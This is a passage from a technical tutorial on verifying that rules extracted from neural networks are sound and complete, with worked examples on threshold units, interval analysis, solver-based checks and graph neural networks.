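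| B | sound | sound | sound | unsound |
| C | unsound | sound | sound | unsound |
| D | sound | sound | sound | unsound |

A low threshold makes soundness easier to achieve and completeness harder. At 0.25 set D is still sound, but it now misses the four added inputs. A soundness claim should therefore use the same threshold the system uses to make decisions. If a bank grants a loan only when the output reaches 0.7, a proof for 0.5 doesn't show that the rules describe its decisions.

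### What follows from the rules

The background logic determines which conclusions follow from a rule set. One choice is whether to apply the rules once or repeatedly. Lehmann and colleagues compare a network with a single application of the rules. They define an operator T_P, which takes the set of statements true in the input and returns the heads of all rules whose bodies hold in that set. The rules match the network if, on every input, T_P gives the same result as one pass through the network.

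In one example, about the Loch Ness monster, the extracted rules include "if Nessie is a fairy-tale creature, she is immortal", "if she is immortal, she is a dragon" and "if she is a dragon, she is a tourist attraction". If the only true input is that she is a fairy-tale creature, applying the rules once yields only that she is immortal. Someone who chains the rules will also conclude that she is a dragon and a tourist attraction, which a network that matches a single application would not output. The rules are therefore faithful if "follows" means a single application, but unsound if it includes chaining. Repeated application is a fair comparison for a network that feeds its outputs back into its inputs, and researchers have built such networks.

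When rules contain negation, applying them repeatedly may never produce a stable result. Another small program by Lehmann and colleagues has two statements, p and q, and four rules: conclude p if neither is true; conclude p if both are true; conclude q if p is true and q is not; and conclude q if both are true. A network with one hidden unit per rule exactly reproduces a single application of the rules. If nothing is true at the start, the first application gives only p, the second gives only q, and the third gives nothing, so the cycle repeats forever. Because p is true only at some steps, anyone who claims that these rules "entail" p has to specify the step.

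Negation has two common meanings. Classical negation requires evidence that a statement is false, while default negation requires only that nothing shows it to be true. Logics that use default negation are nonmonotonic, which means a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. For example, a unit might output 1 only when one input records employment and another records that the bank has confirmed a clean credit history. The rule "if employed and not in default, grant the loan" is then sound under classical negation. It is unsound under default negation because it also fires for an employed applicant whose credit history nobody has checked, and the unit outputs 0 for that applicant.

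Garcez (2002) allowed both kinds of negation in one program and showed that networks with a single hidden layer can compute the program's answer sets. An answer set is a set of conclusions that the rules derive from scratch when each default "not" is evaluated against that same set. The two rules "if not p, then q" and "if not q, then p" have two answer sets, one with only p and one with only q. A soundness claim for such rules must specify whether a conclusion has to appear in every answer set or whether one is enough.

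A language without negation avoids these complications but can express less. Its rules are monotone, meaning that making more inputs true never removes a conclusion. If a unit outputs 1 exactly when a is 1 and b is 0, the only sound rule set without negation is the empty one. The rule "if a, then 1" fails when b is also 1. For the same reason, some networks cannot be matched by any Datalog program without negation. Lehmann and colleagues also proved that each function expressible without negation has exactly one program free of redundant rules and conditions. With negation there may be several, so two testers can extract different rule sets from the same network, both faithful and neither reducible to the other.

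### Valid inference from rounded values

Every step in a chain of rules can be logically valid and the conclusion still unsound. Suppose that whenever input p is 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ each have an activation of 0.6. The output unit adds the two activations and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1.5. An extraction method that rounds activations to the nearest whole number would produce three rules:

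- if p, then h₁
- if p, then h₂
- if h₁ and h₂, then 1

The rules imply "if p, then 1", but the sum is 1.2, so the output unit doesn't fire. The mistake is that "h₁" changes meaning between rules. In the first rule it means that the activation is at least 0.5, while the third rule is right only if the activations are close to 1.

One repair is to give h₁ and h₂ a single, stricter meaning, such as an activation of at least 0.75. The third rule is then sound, because two such activations add up to at least 1.5, and the first two rules are false and disappear. But the rules are no longer complete. On an input where the activations are 1 and 0.6, the sum is 1.6 and the output is 1, but h₂ no longer counts as true, so no rule fires. A method could recover this case with several levels per unit, such as "h₁ at least 0.9 and h₂ at least 0.6", but it would need more rules.

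Soundness also depends on which activations count as false. Suppose the output unit instead subtracts h₂ from h₁ and outputs 1 when the result is at least 0.8. The rule "if h₁ and not h₂, then 1" is correct when h₁ is exactly 1 and h₂ is exactly 0. If h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.4, h₂ rounds to false, but the difference is only 0.6, so the rule gives the wrong output.

### The soundness proof of Garcez, Broda and Gabbay

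The best-known soundness proof for propositional rules, by Garcez and colleagues in 2001, covers rules with default negation. They defined an ordering on the input vectors to avoid trying every input.

An algorithm for monotone functions by Lehmann and colleagues shows how an ordering can help. It tries the inputs in increasing order of the number of ones they contain. Whenever the network outputs 1, the algorithm adds a rule whose body lists those ones, unless an existing rule already fires on that input. On the example unit, it adds no rules for inputs with fewer than two ones. With two ones, 1100, 1010 and 1001 each produce a rule. With three ones, only 0111 adds a rule, because the first three rules already cover 1110, 1101 and 1011. These four rules form set D.

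The extracted rules are faithful because they are both complete and sound. They are complete because the algorithm checks every input on which the network outputs 1 and adds a rule if none already fires there. They are sound because each rule came from an input on which the network outputs 1, and any other input on which the rule fires has 1s in all the same positions and perhaps more. Since the network is monotone, it outputs 1 on that input too. Only the soundness argument uses monotonicity, so on a network that isn't monotone, the algorithm would still produce complete rules, but they could be unsound.

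This approach can still work when an input has a negative weight. If d has a negative weight in a single unit, reversing the order for d so that 0 counts as more than 1 restores the pattern. The rules then contain "not d". The approach fails when an input raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. The simplest example is a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Changing a from 0 to 1 turns the output on if b is 0 and off if b is 1, so neither order for a works.

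Garcez and colleagues define a partial ordering on input vectors, so some pairs are unordered. Their pruning rules use this ordering to avoid unnecessary queries, and separate simplification rules shorten the extracted rule set. For what they call regular networks, a class defined by restrictions on the structure of the weights, the method is pedagogical and they prove that the extraction is sound and complete.

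Most trained networks are not regular, but Garcez and colleagues show that they always contain regularities in their subnetworks. The method therefore becomes decompositional, extracting rules from each subnetwork and then combining them. In a 1998 report on the method, Garcez and colleagues write that the combination preserves soundness but that they "have to drop completeness". The rounding example shows one way this can happen. When subnetworks meet at a graded hidden unit, a definition of "true" strict enough to keep the combined rules sound can exclude some inputs on which the whole network outputs 1.

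Garcez and colleagues also tested the method on textbook examples and real-world problems, and concluded that it can achieve very high fidelity. If a rule set is sound and has two classes and a default of 0, every disagreement is an input on which the network outputs 1 and no rule fires, so the gap between its fidelity and 100% is the share of inputs that the rules miss. Lehmann and colleagues wanted to compare their algorithms with the system but found that it was no longer available, so their work does not provide independent confirmation.

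### Reading formulas from Łukasiewicz networks

Another way to avoid rounding errors is to use a logic whose truth values are themselves graded. In Łukasiewicz logic a statement can have any value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and simple arithmetic defines the connectives:

- not x = 1 − x
- x ⊗ y = max(0, x + y − 1), a form of "and"
- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), a form of "or"

These connectives match the ordinary ones when the values are 0 and 1. When two hidden units each have the value 0.6, their "and" is 0.2, so the logic keeps the information that was lost in rounding.

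Some network units compute exactly these functions. One example is a unit whose activation function leaves sums between 0 and 1 unchanged and sets lower sums to 0 and higher sums to 1. With two inputs of weight 1, it computes x ⊗ y when the bias is −1 and x ⊕ y when the bias is 0. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* uses the general version of this result. If p inputs have weight 1 and n inputs have weight −1, the unit is an "and" when the bias is 1 − p and an "or" when the bias is n, with "not" applied to each input with a negative weight. When every unit fits one of these patterns, a reader can write down the network's formula layer by layer, and the formula gives the same number as the network on every input.

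Training must therefore push the weights to −1, 0 or 1, and even then a unit may fit neither pattern. Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. An "and" would need a bias of −2 and an "or" a bias of 0. On inputs of 0 and 1, this unit outputs 1 when at least two of the three are 1. The extraction method splits such a unit into a chain of two-input units whose biases add up to the original one. For this unit, the candidates include (x ⊕ y) ⊗ z and (x ⊗ y) ⊕ z. The method ranks them by their similarity to the unit,

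λ = e^(−mean absolute error)

which equals 1 for a perfect match. Each of the two candidates is wrong on one of the eight combinations of 0 and 1, so both have a λ of e^(−1/8), or about 0.88. But the first gives 0 on 110, where the unit gives 1, so it is sound and incomplete. The second gives 1 on 001, where the unit gives 0, and is unsound. Like fidelity, λ measures the size of the error and not its direction, so a tester who needs soundness has to check which way each approximation errs.

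The approximation comes from the splitting procedure, not from the logic. By McNaughton's theorem, which the paper cites, every continuous function made of linear pieces with integer coefficients has a Łukasiewicz formula. Any unit of this type with whole-number weights and bias computes such a function. For the three-input unit, ((x ⊗ y) ⊕ z) ⊗ (x ⊕ y) is exact on all values from 0 to 1. The splitting procedure can't find this formula because the procedure uses each input only once, while the formula uses x and y twice.

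The paper's main theoretical result concerns residual networks, in which a shortcut carries the input of a block of layers past the block and a merge unit adds it to the block's output. Both have a weight of 1, so the merge unit is exactly an "and" if its bias is −1 and exactly an "or" if its bias is 0, whatever the weights inside the block. This requires the block's output to lie between 0 and 1, which the paper's definition assumes but an unrestricted weighted sum doesn't guarantee. The result alone also doesn't make the rules for the whole network sound, because an exact "and" between two approximate formulas is still approximate.

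On the MONK-3 problem, one training run produced a network in which every unit fits a pattern. It computes y = body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour, then y ⊗ y, then negates the result. The paper simplifies this to "not (body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour)", which is correct on this task because y ⊗ y equals y when y is 0 or 1. At y = 0.5, however, y ⊗ y is 0, so the network outputs 1 while the simplified formula gives 0.5. The short formula's exactness therefore depends on the background theory that all inputs are 0 or 1. Its 97.2% accuracy measures how well it matches the labels, not the network.

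The paper calls this the only fully exact formula in its experiments, but its formula for heart disease also appears to qualify, because all three units behind it, as printed, fit the "and" pattern. The heart disease formula uses five of 22 inputs, and the paper cites as a strength of the method that all five are established predictors of coronary artery disease. That is evidence about the domain, and it would be just as strong if the formula misrepresented the network. The paper also reports 85.0% accuracy for the formula on held-out patients, which is hard to reconcile with its results table, where all ten runs of the same training method have an accuracy of 60.0%.

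Requiring an exact formula also makes training harder. Across six benchmarks and three training methods, average accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%. The method that produced the MONK-3 formula brought the weights to whole numbers in all ten runs on that problem but in none of the ten on breast cancer. When an exact formula does exist, though, the choice of threshold no longer affects soundness, because the formula and the network give the same number on every input the claim covers, and so fall on the same side of any threshold.

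## Checking whether every extracted rule is sound

A soundness check is a search for a counterexample, an input on which a rule fires but the network does not give the rule's conclusion. A tester can check the rules one at a time, because a set of rules is sound exactly when every rule in it is sound. This holds when the rules are unordered and applied only once. In an ordered list, a rule fires only if no earlier rule did, so the tester has to add that condition to the rule's body.

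### Searching for a counterexample

Set C contains the rule "if a, then 1". Testing it means fixing a at 1, as the body requires, and finding the lowest value of 2a + b + c + d when b, c and d are free. Since all three have positive weights, the minimum is 2, at input 1000. This is below the threshold of 3, so the unit outputs 0 and the rule is unsound. For set C's other rule, "if b and c and d, then 1", only a is free, and the minimum is 3, at 0111, so that rule is sound. The minimum is also 3 for each of the other three rules in set D, so all of set D is sound. If a background theory excludes 1000, the minimum for "if a, then 1" rises to 3, and that rule is sound too.

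For a single unit, the search is easy with any number of inputs, because the tester can set each free input separately to whichever value lowers the sum. This does not work for a network with hidden layers, because an input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another.

A tester who can't calculate the minimum can try to find upper and lower bounds on it. Any input that satisfies the body gives an output at or above the minimum, so one output below the threshold refutes the rule. A mathematical lower bound on the minimum proves the rule if it reaches the threshold. If the lowest output found is above the threshold and the lower bound is below it, the rule remains undecided. Random testing can refute a rule but can't prove one, because it doesn't provide a lower bound.

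### Validity interval analysis

In the mid-1990s, Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, presented a way to calculate such bounds for a whole network. Validity interval analysis assumes that a counterexample exists and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give every unit an interval that contains all its possible activations. The rule's body sets the intervals of the inputs it mentions, and all other intervals start as wide as possible.
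2. Restrict the output unit's interval to values that would contradict the rule's conclusion.
3. Working forward, calculate the lowest and highest sum each unit can receive from the layer before it, and narrow its interval to match.
4. Working backward, calculate the lowest and highest activation each unit can have without violating the intervals of the next layer, and narrow its interval again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes or no activation satisfies all the constraints.

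Thrun calculates the limits with linear programming, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The activation function must be monotonic so that an interval of activations corresponds to an interval of sums. No step removes an activation that a counterexample could have, so if the intervals become contradictory, no counterexample exists and the rule is sound.

A small network shows what the analysis can and can't do. It has three inputs, p, q and r, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden units:

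h₁ = p, h₂ = q, h₃ = ReLU(2r − p − q)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is an activation function that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. The network adds the three hidden values and outputs 1 if the total, s, is at least 1.5. Here s is the larger of p + q and 2r, so its true minimum is easy to work out and compare with the bounds.

| Body of the rule (head: 1) | Lower bound on s after one forward pass | True minimum of s | Result of the full analysis | Is the rule sound? |
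|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 0.9 and q ≥ 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | proof | yes |
| q = 0 and r = 1 | 1 | 2 | proof | yes |
| r = 1 | 0 | 2 | none | yes |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | none | no |

In the first row, h₁ and h₂ are both at least 0.9 and h₃ is at least 0, so s is at least 1.8. A counterexample would need s below 1.5, which contradicts this bound.

The rule with q = 0 and r = 1 needs the backward step. The forward bound is only 1, because h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₃, which is 2 − p, lies between 1 and 2. Suppose s is below 1.5. Since h₃ is at least 1, h₁ and p must both be below 0.5. Since h₁ is at least 0, h₃ must be below 1.5, so p must be above 0.5. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so the rule is sound.

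With r = 1 alone, the analysis can't narrow the intervals for p and q. Assuming that s is below 1.5 limits h₃ to less than 1.5, so p + q must be more than 0.5, but either one can still be 0 if the other is more than 0.5. The lower bound on s therefore stays at 0, which combines h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 0. These values can't occur together, because the first two require p and q to be 0 and the third requires both to be 1. The analysis can't rule out this combination because it computes a separate interval for each unit.

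The analysis also fails to prove the rule for p = 1, this time because the rule is wrong. When q = 0 and r = 0, s is 1. The outcome is the same as for the sound rule with r = 1, so a failed bound doesn't show whether a rule is sound. A tester who drops every unproved rule may drop correct ones. Thrun acknowledges this loss and attributes it to analysing one layer of weights at a time. Optimising over several layers together would be more powerful, but Thrun warns that an efficient non-linear method might accept rules that don't describe the network accurately. Such a method can stop at a value lower than its neighbours but above the true minimum.

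Thrun tested the analysis on a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, to calculate the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. Some joint positions would drive the arm into the table it stands on, and the rules had to separate safe positions from unsafe ones. Thrun started each rule as a single position, widened its intervals a little at a time, and used the analysis to check that the wider rule still held. One rule called a position safe whenever the second joint was at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, whatever the other three angles were, and it covered 17.1% of all positions. The first ten rules together covered 30.2% on average and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%, because positions close to the boundary between safe and unsafe needed very narrow rules. Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which contradicts the table of results, where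 100 rules cover 47.8%. All these rules are sound for the network, but they keep the arm off the table only where the network calculates the tip's position correctly.

### Exact checking with constraint solvers

An exact check splits the problem into cases that are easy to solve. A ReLU unit is either active and passes on its sum unchanged, or inactive and outputs 0. Each case fixes every unit's state, which makes the network linear, so linear programming can determine whether any input in that case is a counterexample.

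In the small network, only h₃ can change state. For the rule with r = 1, if h₃ is active, it equals 2 − p − q, so s is 2. If h₃ is inactive, p and q must both be 1, and s is again 2. Since s cannot fall below 1.5 in either case, this proves the rule, which interval analysis could not do. For the rule with p = 1, the inactive case gives s = 1 + q, and q = 0 with r = 0 satisfies all the constraints. The check therefore returns a counterexample, which the tester can confirm by running the network.

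Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so thirty units allow more than a billion. A constraint solver avoids checking most of them by fixing the state of one unit at a time and abandoning a branch as soon as the constraints contradict each other. Interval bounds also help, since a unit whose sum is always positive or always negative has only one case. When the inputs are yes-or-no values and the units use step functions, the tester can instead write the network and the negated rule as one logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver.

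These proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, as Wurm does. In practice, a network rounds its numbers, so an output extremely close to the threshold could fall on the other side.

### How hard the check can be

For ReLU networks, Wurm proved that checking a set of rules is co-NP-complete, whether the rules are propositional, oblique or M-of-N. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the answer is "no" when a rule fails. Wurm's short proof lists which units the counterexample activates and which of the rule's inequalities it satisfies. For an M-of-N rule, it also lists which of the N conditions the counterexample meets. Checking the proof then requires solving a single linear system. "Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any in co-NP, so a method that was fast on every network and rule could be used to solve every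 other problem in co-NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The hardness proof builds a network from a logical puzzle, a list of clauses that each require at least one of three conditions to hold. Each clause has a hidden unit that reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the clause, and the output reaches 1 only if all these units do. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then sound exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Even a rule this short can be hard to check, because the difficulty comes from the network.

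The result concerns the worst case, and many checks are quick, as the single unit shows. A tester should still set a time limit and report each rule as proved, refuted or undecided. A timeout is not even weak evidence that a rule is sound. Refutations are easier for others to verify than proofs, because anyone with the network can run it on the counterexample, whereas to accept a proof they must trust the solver or check its work.

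Researchers had attempted to verify extracted rules before Wurm's paper, although Wurm reports knowing of no earlier attempt. Thrun's validity interval analysis can be applied to any proposed rule with interval conditions, and Thrun even suggests taking the proposals from a decision tree trained on the same data and checking them against the network. Other researchers had verified Datalog rules for graph neural networks. Wurm's contribution is to classify how hard the verification problem is, which the earlier checks described here don't do.

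### Turning a rule's body into a dataset

A Datalog rule has to hold for every possible dataset, so a solver can't simply treat the inputs as a fixed list of variables. For some graph neural networks, however, a few tiny datasets are enough to settle the question. These networks update the list of numbers at each object's vertex layer by layer, and each position in the list is a channel. In a network that adds up information from neighbours, the new list for vertex v is

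σ(b + A·v + Σ_c B_c · (sum of the lists of v's neighbours under relation c))

where v also stands for the vertex's current list, A and the matrices B_c hold the weights, and b is the bias. In the last layer, each channel belongs to one predicate, and the network predicts that predicate for the object if the channel reaches a threshold.

Suppose a one-layer network scores whether a person is at risk of flu by adding 1 for each contact who has flu, and predicts atRisk if the score is at least 1. The rule to check is

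atRisk(x) ← contact(x, y) ∧ flu(y)

The tester replaces the variables with names and turns the rule's body into a dataset of two facts: Alice has been in contact with Bob, and Bob has flu. The network gives Alice a score of 1 and predicts that she is at risk, so the rule passes. Any larger dataset in which the rule fires contains these two facts, possibly under other names. The network's output doesn't depend on names, and additional facts can only raise the score, so this one test shows that the network makes the corresponding prediction on all of these infinitely many datasets.

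The argument fails if additional facts can lower the score. Suppose the network also subtracts 1 for each vaccinated contact. The two-fact dataset still gives a score of 1, but if Alice has also met Carol, who is vaccinated, the score falls to 0. The rule still applies to Alice, but the network no longer makes the prediction. Passing the check therefore proves soundness only for outputs that never fall when facts are added. A rule that fails the check is unsound even if added facts can lower the score, because the small dataset is a counterexample.

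The tester must also allow two variables to stand for the same object. For example, suppose a network requires a score of 2 to predict highRisk(x), and a rule concludes highRisk(x) when x has contact with y and z and both have flu. If y is Bob and z is Carol, the score is 2. If y and z are both Bob, the rule's body still holds but the score is only 1. The rule is therefore unsound unless its body also includes the condition that y and z are different.

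### Why trained R-GCNs had no sound rules

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) applied the check to R-GCN, a popular network for predicting missing facts. R-GCN's weights can be negative, so they first had to identify which outputs never decrease when facts are added to the input.

A channel is called safe if negative weights cannot affect it. All input channels are safe. A channel in a later layer is safe if it has no negative weights and its weight on every unsafe channel in the previous layer is zero. For example, if the third of four channels is unsafe, the weights (1, 0, 0, 2) produce a safe channel, while (1, 0, 1, 4) produce an unsafe one because the third weight is not zero. This test is quick but stricter than necessary, since a negative weight on a channel that can only fall produces a rise. A finer test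 follows the direction of change through the layers and also finds "increasing" channels, which never fall, and "stable" channels, which never change. The small-dataset check is valid for safe, increasing and stable channels.

Unbounded channels are at the other extreme and have no sound rules. Adding a certain pattern of facts lowers such a channel's score, and repeating the pattern lowers it further. In the flu example, the pattern is a vaccinated contact. For any rule, the tester can build a dataset from the rule's body and attach copies of the pattern until the score falls below the threshold. The rule still fires, because adding facts never removes a conclusion in Datalog without negation. Morris and colleagues searched for these patterns by trying 1,000 random combinations of properties and relations for each network. Finding a pattern proves that a channel is unbounded, but a failed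 search does not prove that it isn't.

They trained two-layer networks ten times on each dataset. Three datasets were standard benchmarks. They built others with LogInfer, which applies known rules to a collection of facts and adds the conclusions, so the researchers know what a network should learn. The simplest rules were hierarchy, "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)", and symmetry, "if R(x, y), then R(y, x)". In the "super-hierarchy" datasets, most positive examples followed from such rules. The WN datasets extend a collection of relations between words, and the FB datasets a collection of general facts. The comparison network, MGCN, has the same structure, but training resets every negative weight to zero, so all its channels are safe.

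| Dataset | R-GCN accuracy | Inserted rules sound for R-GCN | MGCN accuracy | Inserted rules sound for MGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN, hierarchy | 98.9% | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| WN, symmetry | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| WN, super-hierarchy | 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 98% |
| FB, hierarchy | 92.2% | 0% | 97.5% | 54% |
| FB, symmetry | 94.0% | 0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| FB, super-hierarchy | 98.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 52% |

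Every output channel of every ordinary R-GCN was unbounded, on these datasets and on the benchmarks. No Datalog rule was sound for any of these networks, including the rules that had generated the data. On the WN super-hierarchy data, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, yet 98% of the inserted rules were sound for one and none for the other. Test accuracy therefore does not show whether a network follows a rule on all datasets.

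Soundness on all datasets is a strict standard, though. The proof shows that adding enough facts will defeat every rule, but the number needed may be unrealistically large. Suppose the flu network subtracts 0.01 for each vaccinated contact and has a threshold of 0.5. One contact with flu is then enough for the prediction unless the person has at least 51 vaccinated contacts. If nobody can have more than 50 contacts, the rule is sound under that background theory, even though the channel is unbounded. Morris and colleagues leave relaxed definitions of soundness to future work. Their result also assumes that the network sums the values of a node's neighbours, whereas the original R-GCN allows dividing that sum by the number of neighbours.

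### Setting small weights to zero

Forbidding all negative weights prevents a network from learning rules with exceptions. As a compromise, Morris and colleagues set only the smallest weights, positive or negative, to zero. After each pass through the training data, they raised the cut-off until more than a chosen share of the output channels was increasing or stable. They tried shares of 0%, 25% and 50%, but only on the smaller datasets because the calculation was too slow for the FB data.

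Two of the datasets mixed ordinary rules with rules that contain a negation, of the form "if R(x, y) and not S(y, z), then T(x, y)". The table gives the accuracy and the average number of sound rules with one or two conditions.

| Training | Hierarchy and negation | Cup and negation | NELLv1 benchmark | WN18RRv1 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R-GCN | 89.0%; 0 rules | 83.3%; 0 rules | 60.4%; 0 rules | 94.0%; 0 rules |
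| Share above 0% | 79.5%; 518 | 77.2%; 323 | 61.2%; 10 | 94.5%; 16 |
| Share above 25% | 71.1%; 957 | 71.2%; 2,043 | 67.4%; 805 | 94.1%; 296 |
| Share above 50% | 69.6%; 3,625 | 66.8%; 2,272 | 71.5%; 1,064 | 95.2%; 225 |
| No negative weights (MGCN) | 66.9%; 3,073 | 62.7%; 4,955 | 91.9%; 3,326 | 95.2%; 688 |

("Cup" rules have three conditions that link four objects in a chain.)

On the mixed data, making rules sound greatly reduced accuracy. With a share of 50%, about a third of the inserted rules without negation became sound, but accuracy fell by 19.4 points on the hierarchy data and 16.5 on the cup data. Part of the loss comes from the test itself, because for the hierarchy data the researchers deliberately included false facts that a network would predict if it learned a negated rule without its negation. Accuracy did not fall in this way on the benchmarks, and on NELLv1 it rose by more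 than 30 points when the researchers removed all negative weights. They explain that the benchmarks' validation data contained few examples from which to choose a good threshold. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold generally got slightly worse on the same validation data. The trade-off between accuracy and sound rules is therefore clear for data with exceptions but uncertain elsewhere.

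The number of increasing and stable channels can also be misleading. Under the paper's definition, a stable channel can depend only on other stable channels, and no input channel is stable, so a stable channel receives nothing from the data and gives the same answer for every object. If that answer is always yes, every rule with that head is sound, and if it is always no, none is. Few channels were stable on the mixed data, but on WN18RRv1 with a share of 50%, 40% of all channels were stable and only 16% were increasing, so much of the apparent progress there came from outputs that had stopped responding to the input.

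### Networks that average

Many graph networks average the values of a node's neighbours instead of adding them. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) proved that very few kinds of rule without negation can be sound for such networks with non-negative weights. An additional fact can still lower the output of these networks, because one more healthy contact reduces the average.

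The flu rule shows why. Suppose it is sound for an averaging network, and give Alice one contact with flu and m contacts about whom nothing is known. The rule fires for every m, so the score must reach the threshold every time. As m grows, the average approaches 0, and the score approaches the one Alice would have with a single contact who doesn't have flu. Because the network's functions are continuous, that score must reach the threshold too. The network therefore predicts atRisk for anybody with any contact at all, and the condition about flu was unnecessary. In general, a sound rule of this kind reduces to simpler sound rules that mention only the properties of x and the relations in which x has some neighbour, never a property of the neighbour. (The argument needs a threshold that the score may equal. If the score had to exceed the threshold, other rules could be sound.)

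There are finitely many of these simpler rules, and each needs only one test dataset, in which a single featureless neighbour supplies all the relations. Morris and Horrocks checked all 360,448 candidates for the WN datasets. On the symmetry data, the averaging network with non-negative weights was 100% accurate but had only 0.4 sound rules on average. A symmetry rule doesn't have the required form, so the network couldn't follow it on all datasets, whatever its accuracy. On WN18RRv1, accuracy was 95.5%, but they found no sound rules.

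Some of the sound rules were absurd, and they revealed a fault that the accuracy figure did not show. For an artificial dataset about universities, one rule had an empty body and concluded that everything is a publication. The network had learned this because publications in the data had no incoming links. On the FB237v1 benchmark, an average of 29 rules had empty bodies.

Morris and Horrocks also show how to build a sound rule for any single prediction. The rule's body describes everything within reach of the object, including the maximum number of neighbours for each relation, so that no additional neighbours can dilute the average. These rules are long, averaging 25 conditions for the university data, but one of the simpler rules was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

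### Networks with scoring functions

In their 2025 paper on networks that predict links with a scoring function, Morris and colleagues extend the small-dataset check to scoring functions that never decrease when a number in either object's list increases. Distance-based functions can't meet this condition. TransE, for example, compares the lists by subtraction, so raising a number can increase the distance and lower the score. Multiplication-based functions such as RESCAL can meet it if their weights are non-negative. RESCAL calculates hᵀMt, where h and t are the two lists and M is a matrix for the relation.

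The choice of scoring function also determines some rules before training begins. DistMult gives the pair (x, y) the same score as (y, x). For a network that uses it, the rule "if A, then parent(y, x)" is therefore sound whenever "if A, then parent(x, y)" is, even though parenthood is not symmetric. A tester can add such rules without checking them.

On the WN datasets with inserted rules, most scoring functions lost a few points of accuracy under the restriction, and between 40% and 92% of the inserted rules were sound. The exception was NAM, which uses a small neural network as its scoring function and whose accuracy on the WN hierarchy data fell from 92.1% to 67.9%. On the benchmarks, the restriction often raised accuracy. With RESCAL, accuracy on fb237v1 rose from 58.8% to 91.0%, and the researchers suggest that the unrestricted networks had overfitted.

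NAM also produced the most sound rules. On the nellv1 benchmark, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound, and so were 176,836 of the 186,592 with two. The network found every true fact in the test set, but its precision, the share of its predictions that were correct, was only 51.7%. Almost every rule is sound for a network that predicts almost everything, so a count of sound rules means little without the network's precision.

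## Checking whether the rules are complete

A completeness check tests whether the rules leave out any of the network's behavior. A rule set can pass every soundness check and still describe only a small part of what a network does. Set B's single rule, "if a and b, then 1", is sound, but it misses four of the inputs on which the unit outputs 1.

### Input coverage and completeness

Some researchers use "completeness" to mean input coverage, which is a different quantity. Set B fires on four of the sixteen inputs (1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111), so its input coverage is 25%. Completeness concerns only the eight inputs on which the unit outputs 1. Set B captures four of these, so its completeness is 50%.

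| Rule set | Inputs on which a rule fires | Positive outputs captured | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 16 | 7 of 8 | no |
| B | 4 of 16 | 4 of 8 | no |
| C | 9 of 16 | 8 of 8 | yes |
| D | 8 of 16 | 8 of 8 | yes |

Sets A and D have the same coverage, but only set D is complete. Higher coverage isn't always better. The unit outputs 1 on half of its inputs, so a rule set that concludes only 1 and fires on more than half of them, as set C does, must be unsound.

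The two quantities are equal when the rules are sound and include rules for every class. For example, a tester could add to set D four rules that conclude 0, with the bodies "not a and not b", "not a and not c", "not a and not d", and "not b and not c and not d". All eight rules are sound, and together they fire on all sixteen inputs and capture all sixteen outputs. This may be why the two quantities now share a name. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, Vilone and Longo (2021) treat the fraction of inputs that no rule covers as the inverse of completeness, much as El Mekkaoui and colleagues do. *Explainability in action*, a 2026 study of explanation methods for health data, uses the clearer word "coverage" and measures precision separately.

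### What a default class adds

With a default class, even a rule set with no rules gives an answer for every input, but the default adds no knowledge of the network. Set B returns 0 on both 0000 and 0111 because no rule fires. This is right for 0000 and wrong for 0111, and a reader can't tell which is which. If the default were 1, set B would output 1 wherever the unit does, but half of those answers would come from the default. A tester should therefore switch off the default when measuring coverage or completeness.

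A default of 0 is correct on all the remaining inputs only if the rules are complete. Anyone who ends a rule list with "otherwise 0" and presents it as a description of the network is therefore claiming completeness and should provide evidence for it.

### Looking for missed inputs

To measure input coverage, a tester draws inputs from a stated distribution and counts how often at least one rule fires, without running the network. To estimate completeness, the tester runs the network on the sample, keeps the inputs on which it outputs 1, and calculates the share on which a rule also concludes 1. Only these positive cases count towards the sample size. Suppose 1,000 draws include 20 positive cases and the rules capture all 20. Rules that miss 14% of positive cases overall would still capture all 20 about one time in twenty.

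Sampling can refute completeness but can't prove it for a large input space. A proof has to show that the network never outputs 1 when no rule fires. For set B, setting a to 0 stops the only rule from firing. The largest possible sum is then 3, at 0111, so the unit outputs 1 and set B is incomplete. For set D, a counterexample would have to make all four rule bodies false. If a is 1, then b, c and d must all be 0, and the sum is 2. If a is 0, at least one of b, c and d must also be 0, so the sum is at most 2. The unit outputs 0 in both cases, so set D is complete.

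A soundness check can take the rules one at a time, but a completeness check has to consider them together, because an input is captured if any one rule fires. A body with three conditions can fail in three ways, so ten such bodies can fail together in 59,049 ways. A constraint solver can treat the check as a soundness check on one long rule, "if none of the bodies holds, the output is 0". Wurm's definition of a propositional rule allows a body like this, so checking completeness is also co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. It can be hard even for an empty rule set, which is complete only if the network never outputs 1.

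### How Neural-LP makes a prediction

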